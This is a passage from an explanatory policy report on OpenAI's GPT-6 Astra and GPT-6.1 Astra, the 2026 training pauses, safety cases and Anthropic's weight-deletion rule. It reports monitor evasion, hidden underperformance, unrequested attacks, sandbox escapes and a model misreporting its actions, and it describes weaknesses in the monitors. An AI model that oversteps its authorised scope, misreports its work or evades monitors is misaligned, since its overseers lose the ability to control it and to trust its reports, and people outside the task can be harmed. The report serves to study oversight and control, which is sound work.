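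A bigger concern is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, as OpenAI admits in its *Safety overview* (2026). The monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which users told the models how to write this reasoning, for example, to avoid certain words. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its reasoning this well might also be able to hide a plan from the monitors.

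Astra also relies less on written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes. AISI cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra could evade monitoring if told to. It asked the model to sabotage copies of the company's internal services while appearing to code normally. A monitor with full visibility and a low threshold for flagging caught nearly every attempt, but Astra sometimes avoided triggering a top-priority alert in the system OpenAI actually uses. Only a top-priority alert starts the second 30-minute clock, so in those cases nobody would have been required to pause anything.

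Deliberate underperformance was even harder to detect. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks and hide it, the first layer of the production monitor caught 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this covertly. That is a problem for any framework based on capability thresholds, because a model that hid its abilities could score below a threshold it had actually crossed. There is no sign that Astra hid its abilities in its hacking tests, where it scored extremely well.

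These tests measured what Astra can do when instructed, and mostly do not show that it would evade monitoring on its own. A less reassuring result came from a test in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy. Merely mentioning that its reasoning was monitored made Astra write out much less of it, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

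### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

The table compares what OpenAI did with what its framework demands.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | What the framework demands |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks | A review of safeguards that may have failed, but no pause |
| From 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls | A halt to development, if the model is Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
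| Until 28 August | Held back its largest reinforcement learning run | The same, if a future version of Astra counts as further development of Astra |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
| 3 September | Began the release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of deployment |

OpenAI's handling of Astra differed most from Anthropic's old policy in the weeks after 7 August. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model that "reaches" the Critical threshold, but at that point it had not confirmed that Astra had done so, only failed to rule it out. Anthropic's old policy would have treated such a model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls in case Astra was Critical but did not stop all work on it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*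 (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

OpenAI had already specified the new controls by the time it confirmed that Astra was Critical, so the halt requirement had no effect. It announced the designation in the same post as its finding that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

That is defensible if the controls were good enough for the work that continued in August. But it also lets a company avoid ever halting by describing a model as possibly Critical until its safeguards are ready, and only then as Critical. There is no evidence that OpenAI timed the designation to avoid a halt, and it spent the 25 days gathering evidence about the model.

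A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and told it to break in, without suggesting how. It succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

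Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results when it tested the model on current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the main set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI could have argued that Astra was only High, because a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. It deserves some credit for choosing the stricter label, but by September that label placed little extra burden on the company because the safeguards it would require were already in place.

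### Who checked the safeguards

OpenAI's staff assessed the safeguards in an internal Safeguards Report and published a summary that left out details useful to attackers. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on the full report, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The framework allows OpenAI to make this final judgement internally.

For misuse, OpenAI considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at major financial systems. For each, it asked how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needed. It then tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. The method is sensible, but readers cannot easily tell from the summary how much remaining risk OpenAI was prepared to accept.

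The case for safety during development is harder to assess. OpenAI says, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its commercial products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That is a good argument for using such safeguards in research, but it does not show that the research environment can contain a model as capable as Astra.

A test called Sandbox Bench gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI asked models to break into 22 pieces of software similar to those in its internal systems. Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI said its security does not depend on this software alone because there are further layers of containment around it. A test of all the layers together would be more useful. In August the company said it was investing in automated attacks on its own security boundaries, but it reported no results at the time.

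The outside organisations examined Astra itself. Irregular measured its hacking ability, and Apollo Research had three days to look for signs that it would deceive people or sabotage its work. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

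AISI tested Astra's alignment and some abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to finish testing the monitoring in realistic tasks. None of these studies examined whether OpenAI's research clusters were secure. An auditor able to read the Safeguards Report and try to break out of the clusters could have checked more directly whether OpenAI met the framework's requirement.

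On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### A restricted version for the public

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that access to GPT-6 Astra would start on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and extend to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. The public got a restricted version. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that this version would help with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, but not with creating exploits.

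Several safeguards keep the rest of the capability from the public. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI also uses classifiers to check conversations as they happen and looks for signs of abuse afterwards. If an account seems risky, Astra refuses a wider range of requests. Users can therefore end up in a stricter tier without applying for anything, as some customers did in February when OpenAI sent their requests to a weaker model.

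OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, the Trusted Access tier open to individuals. It later offered a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers, starting with a selected few.

OpenAI also put a version of its internal monitoring into the product. The system checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever a customer has the model use tools, and automatically stops actions that may be unauthorised. OpenAI's own apps may then ask the user to review the action, while in the API the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitoring could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

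Asking the user for approval works well when Astra is about to delete the user's own files, but less well when the action would affect somebody else. A user who wants a task finished has a reason to approve the action, and can't give permission on behalf of the company whose systems Astra is about to enter.

### Attacks that nobody requested

OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date, and most of its own tests support this. After the July incident, it built a test that gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a serious attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did.

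Astra also misbehaved in some tests of ordinary work. In one, the models ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and Astra tried to get around it 19% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the older model. In one case, Astra found a password-like key inside a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

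AISI's results were much less favourable. It simulated a difficult hacking test in which earlier attempts had failed and the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software unrelated to its task by trying to get malicious code accepted into a project. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they rely on.

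On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out simulated attacks that nobody had requested more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during these tests, so the figures do not show how often the public product would behave this way.

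In an earlier round of the test, described in the system card, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission before acting, but in 27% of cases it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's test but worse in AISI's. One possible explanation is that Astra had learned to leave test equipment alone but not to respect the limits of a task more generally. OpenAI's training penalised cheating, and attacking the planted target would have been an obvious way to cheat. Astra is also more capable, so it may complete attacks that Sol would start but fail to finish. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

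Astra may also have behaved badly because it realised it was in a simulation. It often considered this possibility in its reasoning, and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that it is in a simulation. AISI was running further experiments to test this, but noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits.

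It would be unwise to dismiss the simulated attacks on the grounds that Astra may have recognised the simulation, because AI agents have also acted against real targets. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which agents with open internet access, and some of their safety filters off, took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

### Why vetting users does not address this

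OpenAI's access programme is meant to keep Astra's hacking ability away from people who would misuse it. In AISI's simulation, the user had not asked for an attack on anyone outside the test. An honest security researcher with verified documents and a hardware key could give Astra the same task and get the same behaviour.

Vetting might increase this risk. Approved users have fewer restrictions on security work and are much more likely than ordinary customers to give Astra long, difficult hacking tasks. AISI saw the attacks under these conditions.

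The programme can still help indirectly. OpenAI knows whom to contact if an approved customer's agent attacks someone, and it could require these customers to state exactly which systems the model may access. AISI's results suggest that clear instructions make a large difference. But instructions alone are not enough, because at a rate of 2 attacks in 500 runs, a team that ran 5,000 similar tasks would see about 20 attacks.

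The remaining safeguards are Astra's training, the limits on what its tools can reach, and the monitor. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long hacking simulations, so API users may struggle to monitor it independently. OpenAI's monitor has access to the full reasoning and the actions, so it offers better protection, but only if it detects an attack early enough.

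OpenAI's customer checks also do not apply to its own research. On 20 September, shortly before the company again paused work on its most capable models, an agent got past network restrictions during a training run.

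## GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses of late 2026

In late September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During that time it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Two months later Anthropic announced that it was delaying training of its next model. Both companies kept selling their existing models.

### Eleven days in September

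On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI had meant to cut it off from the internet but had misconfigured DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Business Today reported that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The model could have been online for about 18 minutes before anyone looked at what it was doing.

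OpenAI stopped that training run. OpenAI also paused training, evaluation, and inference involving tool use for its most capable models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause affected how OpenAI's staff used these models as well as how they trained them.

OpenAI blamed the DNS incident for the pause, but press reports also describe earlier incidents. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that it emerged shortly before the pause that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites. The agents had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. Infocom cites a TechCrunch report of an agent that got into a public chatbot service during a training task, which exposed users'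 images. The DNS incident and the earlier ones probably both contributed to the pause. A single brief escape would not obviously justify stopping work on every leading model, but the latest in a series might.

It is unclear exactly what OpenAI paused. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes a halt to training on tasks that involve external tools. When OpenAI later described the restart, it mentioned reinforcement learning and internal inference but not pretraining. Pretraining may have continued throughout, since a model has no tools to misuse at that stage.

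Some tool use probably continued too. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that OpenAI used its strongest models for this. The exception is sensible, since OpenAI needed to know whether its repairs worked. But the pause had begun with an escape, and the tests probably meant running very capable models with instructions to escape.

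The pause did not interrupt sales or new releases. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the incident.

### What OpenAI repaired before resuming

OpenAI would resume only once it felt confident that additional safeguards and alignment improvements were in place, according to a Washington Post report cited in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It resumed on 1 October and published its account of the repairs on 23 October, so outsiders could not assess the evidence until three weeks after the restart.

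The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents discovered badly configured services and unknown flaws in open-source software. The agents used both to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, as the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had done. This happened about a month after OpenAI tightened its training environment and restarted its largest run.

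OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes more effort.

Other evidence about the monitors was less favourable. On 22 October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

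OpenAI also made it faster to stop a model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work now stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is a clear improvement on the August procedure, under which up to an hour could pass before anyone stopped a model. But the 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop, which happens later if the model hides what it is doing.

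Most of these repairs concern containment, monitoring and shutdown. OpenAI's stated condition also included alignment improvements, but the reports of the restart describe none. Eleven days is a short time to change how a model tends to behave, so OpenAI may have decided that better containment was enough to resume.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was designed to do complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had decided against releasing it.

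Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it did not reliably tell them what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. It could carry on with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

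These faults make each other worse. A user can undo some of the damage if an agent admits it overstepped, but has no reason to check if the agent misreports its work.

There is little public evidence. The Free Press Journal reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them or say how much worse it did. Some coverage of the decision quoted AISI's results on unrequested supply-chain attacks, but those are for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Eastern Eye adds that GPT-6 Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

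OpenAI withheld one model for going beyond its authorised scope while selling another that had done the same in a government test. This may be because OpenAI compares each model with the one before it. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's own tests, while GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on at least two. Jain spoke of a "bar", which suggests a fixed standard, but OpenAI has not said publicly where the bar is. It also did not attribute the decision to a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which mainly covers what a model can do rather than whether it respects a user's limits.

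GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, being less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before it has finished a task. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles without exceeding its permitted scope. If an agent has to update a database but lacks permission, a lazy one gives up, while an overeager one may use an administrator's password it finds in a file. Training that rewards only the finished update would favour the overeager agent.

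OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept developing the model. Digital Trends reports that the company planned to investigate why the model had got worse and to keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol, which by its account came close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI wants developers to produce documentation before they continue frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" but doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

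Compared with a capability threshold, a safety case reverses the burden of proof, since the developer has to justify continuing. For a training run, the argument might go roughly as follows:

1. The model cannot get out of its training environment. The evidence would be attempts by other models to escape from it.
2. If the model does get out, monitors will notice and staff will stop it before it does serious harm. The evidence would be drills and replays of past incidents.
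3. The model is not inclined to try. The evidence would be tests of its behaviour and a study of what its training rewarded.

OpenAI has some evidence for the second step. It replayed the recorded activity from the July attack through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours later. But the monitoring's developers already knew about the attack, so this is a fairly easy test. METR and Redwood's discovery that agents could hide hundreds of actions would defeat this step if the patch did not work.

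GPT-6.1 Astra would have had trouble at the third step. OpenAI could still have argued for training it further in a sealed environment, where the first two steps matter most, while accepting that it was not fit to release to customers.

OpenAI's post of 18 November on managing frontier risk similarly distinguishes between its three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Once employees start using a model, they may give it access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, so containment protects much less. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring for attempts to get around security limits or send data to unauthorised places. At external release, it adds protection against misuse by customers. OpenAI acknowledged that requiring safety cases would slow its releases.

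OpenAI writes the safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, but outsiders will now examine part of the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their safeguards, whether strong testing makes models attempt this, whether they have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts.

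These questions are close to the ones a safety case has to answer. The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September, when he said evaluators would have the same access as employees.

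In the same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Anthropic's halts in August and delay in November

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations with faulty settings. The August halts therefore look like a response to incidents, much like OpenAI's pauses.

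Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards for the next generation of models, not to an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

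Anthropic told investors about the delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining for "more than a month". The prospectus gave only one purpose, protecting the model's weights from theft, while the essay added better alignment. Anthropic may have left the alignment aim out of the prospectus, or may have added it after deciding on the delay.

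Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic decides which work is exempt, which could be difficult because a better method for training models to follow instructions might count as either safety or capabilities research.

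| What stopped | When | What prompted it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | Apparently, break-ins during faulty evaluations | Sales of existing models |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet during training | Sales, new releases and tests of containment |
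| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | The model exceeded its scope and misreported its work | Work on the underlying model |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January, at least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment | Sales of existing models and safety research |

### Real stops or affordable delays?

Outsiders have little direct proof that these pauses took place. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The post still accepts that the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's account. While testing its containment, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers have since released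 updated versions and a public record of the flaw. This supports OpenAI's claim that it was doing serious security work, but doesn't prove that training stopped.

The pauses also had real drawbacks, though these are hard to measure. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, and an 11-day pause would use up about an eighth. These are upper limits, since both companies kept doing other research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks of lost progress would therefore equal about 12 weeks at the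 old pace.

Even so, the second reading fits what the companies stopped. They almost always stopped things that customers could not see and kept the products that earned money. OpenAI launched two models during its September pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, in the month when pretraining should have begun. It has held back the general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve, but it still sells its existing models.

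GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks, and the news came out a day before its annual developer conference. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship and lost only the extra revenue that a somewhat better model would have earned.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI. The rise is weak evidence that investors saw little harm in the company's delay, because an index provider was adding the newly listed stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

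The two readings are compatible. These were real partial pauses, and at least OpenAI found dangerous flaws that it might otherwise have missed. They were also short, and the companies could fund them from sales of other models. A harder test would be a pause long enough for a competitor to take the lead, or the voluntary withdrawal of a popular model. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but neither it nor Anthropic faced that test in 2026. The closest case is Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos-class models from the general public until June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

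### Proposals for shared limits

If a company loses its lead by pausing, one remedy is to make its competitors slow down too. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

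Under his proposal, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days. The proposal would make some of the companies' voluntary measures from 2026 mandatory, and someone other than the chief executive would decide when a pause could end.

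Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks it does not go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an agreement, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to align very capable models. If it takes only a year or two, a domestic slowdown might be enough.

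Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want common safety standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a limit. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI has found harder as models become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They left open who would enforce the limits and what governments' role would be.

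The proposal depends on a measure of capability that all companies accept. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes steadily as models improve, so it could give earlier warning than a test that a model suddenly passes. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity over time, but according to Infocom, OpenAI calculated the figures from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

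## Deleting model weights

None of the pauses of 2026 removed a model from its developer's servers. Even when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the underlying model. For 16 months, Anthropic had a rule that went further and required deleting a model's weights in one situation.

Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy, "In the security context, we will delete model weights." The rule applied if a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had not met it, and no interim measure could protect the weights well enough.

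The deletion rule follows from a limit on storage. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the model was far enough below the next set of thresholds. If a model met neither condition and Anthropic could not make storing it safe, Anthropic had to delete it.

The limit on storage covers more models than the deletion rule does. A model too close to the ASL-4 thresholds would fail both conditions for storage, but the deletion rule, in section 6.2 of the policy, covers only models that need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic planned to define stronger safeguards before it trained a model that needed them. If it had accidentally trained such a model first, it would have had no instructions for handling it.

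Anthropic also left open which copies it would delete. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, keep backups and make specialised versions, and cloud companies may hold copies to serve customers. The policy set no deadline beyond a general duty to act promptly, and did not require anyone outside the company to confirm the deletion. Anthropic promised to rehearse pausing training, responding to a security incident involving weights, and handling severe jailbreaks, but did not name deletion among the scenarios.

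### From an option to a duty, and out of the policy

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, executives would consider deleting a model's weights if the model exceeded the next safety level during training. Any kind of danger could justify deletion. Anthropic counted the chance that a model would escape while staff were using it among the risks of merely possessing the model.

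In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic changed deletion from an option to a requirement, but only when security is inadequate. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the same wording.

| Version | In force from | When deletion comes up | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | A model passes the next safety level during training | Lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them |
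| 2.0 to 2.2 | 15 October 2024 | Neither the required security nor an interim measure is adequate | Delete the weights |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | 24 February 2026 | Not mentioned | Nothing specified |

The duty to delete weights kept its wording but became weaker because it depended on the security standard. In 2023 Anthropic wanted theft to be expensive even for states. The standard in version 2.0 of its policy excluded states that specifically targeted the company, and version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders. Each change made the standard easier to meet, so deletion became less likely.

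Anthropic's reasons for the last change also weaken the case for deletion. Anthropic argues in its changelog that its weapons misuse scenarios involve many people with access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. For a model that can automate research, the main worry is that the model itself will sabotage work inside the company. If Anthropic is right, deleting an ASL-3 model would prevent less harm than the rule's firm wording suggests. But a single theft could also give many people access if the thief published the weights.

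Version 3.0 contains no deletion rule. Anthropic gave the collective action problem as the main reason for the rewrite, without mentioning deletion. In the changelog, it described the new text only as "a comprehensive rewrite". None of the four later updates restored the rule.

The collective action argument is partly persuasive here, since a company that deletes its best model may lose months to its competitors. But the rule applied only when Anthropic could not protect the model even in isolation, and a careful developer does not gain much of a lead from a model that its rivals can steal.

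In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic recommends that every developer give a strong argument that theft of its model weights will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For the most capable models, this would probably mean security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation on its own, and does not explain what should happen to the weights if a developer cannot make the argument.

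Other developers' frameworks do not appear to contain a similar rule. Their pauses, access limits and temporary shutdowns all leave the company with the weights, and OpenAI's framework does not require it to destroy a High or Critical model that it cannot secure. Such a rule would be useless for a developer that has already published its weights, because anyone may have a copy.

### What deletion achieves

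Once a developer destroys every copy of a model, nobody can steal it. This protection does not depend on guards, passwords or network settings, and it does not weaken as attackers improve.

That last advantage matters because a stolen model can become more dangerous. Thieves can train it further and connect it to better tools, while its developer can no longer add a classifier to the stolen copy or fix a jailbreak in it. In its testing rules, Anthropic allowed for the possibility that somebody would steal a model and improve it until it crossed a threshold.

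Deleting model weights does not affect copies that have already been stolen. A developer that discovers a theft therefore gains little by deleting its own copy, unless it expects another theft. Deletion may even be counterproductive, because the developer needs its copy to find out what the thieves can do with the model.

Deletion also leaves behind the training data, the code and the staff's knowledge. Anthropic recognised in 2023 that these were dangerous too, and promised that only employees who needed its training techniques and settings would have access to them. A state that stole this information could train a similar model if it had enough computing power. Most criminals and terrorists could not afford the computing power, so deletion works best against these groups, which the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop.

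After deleting a model, a developer could train an equally dangerous one within months. Section 6.2 dealt with this by also barring Anthropic from training comparable models until it had the required security.

### The loss of evidence

Researchers can't run new tests on a deleted model. They may keep records of old tests, but they could not check whether a frightening result came from the model or from a badly designed test. They would also lose a realistic model for developing safeguards. Version 1.0 called for a detailed post-mortem whenever a model passed a safety level during training, and deleting the weights first would have made that much harder.

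Deletion is especially ill-suited to precautionary classification, which Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. A company that turns out to have been too cautious can remove a classifier, but it can't restore deleted weights. If Anthropic's security had failed in May 2025, the rule could have required it to destroy a model that was never above the threshold.

The irreversibility of deletion is arguably useful, but only if the model was dangerous enough to justify losing it. A company under commercial pressure can end a temporary restriction early, but it cannot quietly bring back a model it has destroyed.

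### When deletion is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows how dangerous a theft would have to be. All the figures here are invented.

A hypothetical developer has a new model whose security will not be ready for six months. Deleting the weights now would cost $500 million in retraining and delay. Keeping them on its ordinary systems would carry a 1% chance of theft each month, or about a 5.9% chance of at least one theft over six months (1 − 0.99⁶). Deletion is worthwhile if the harm from a theft would exceed about $8.5 billion, since 5.9% of that is about $500 million.

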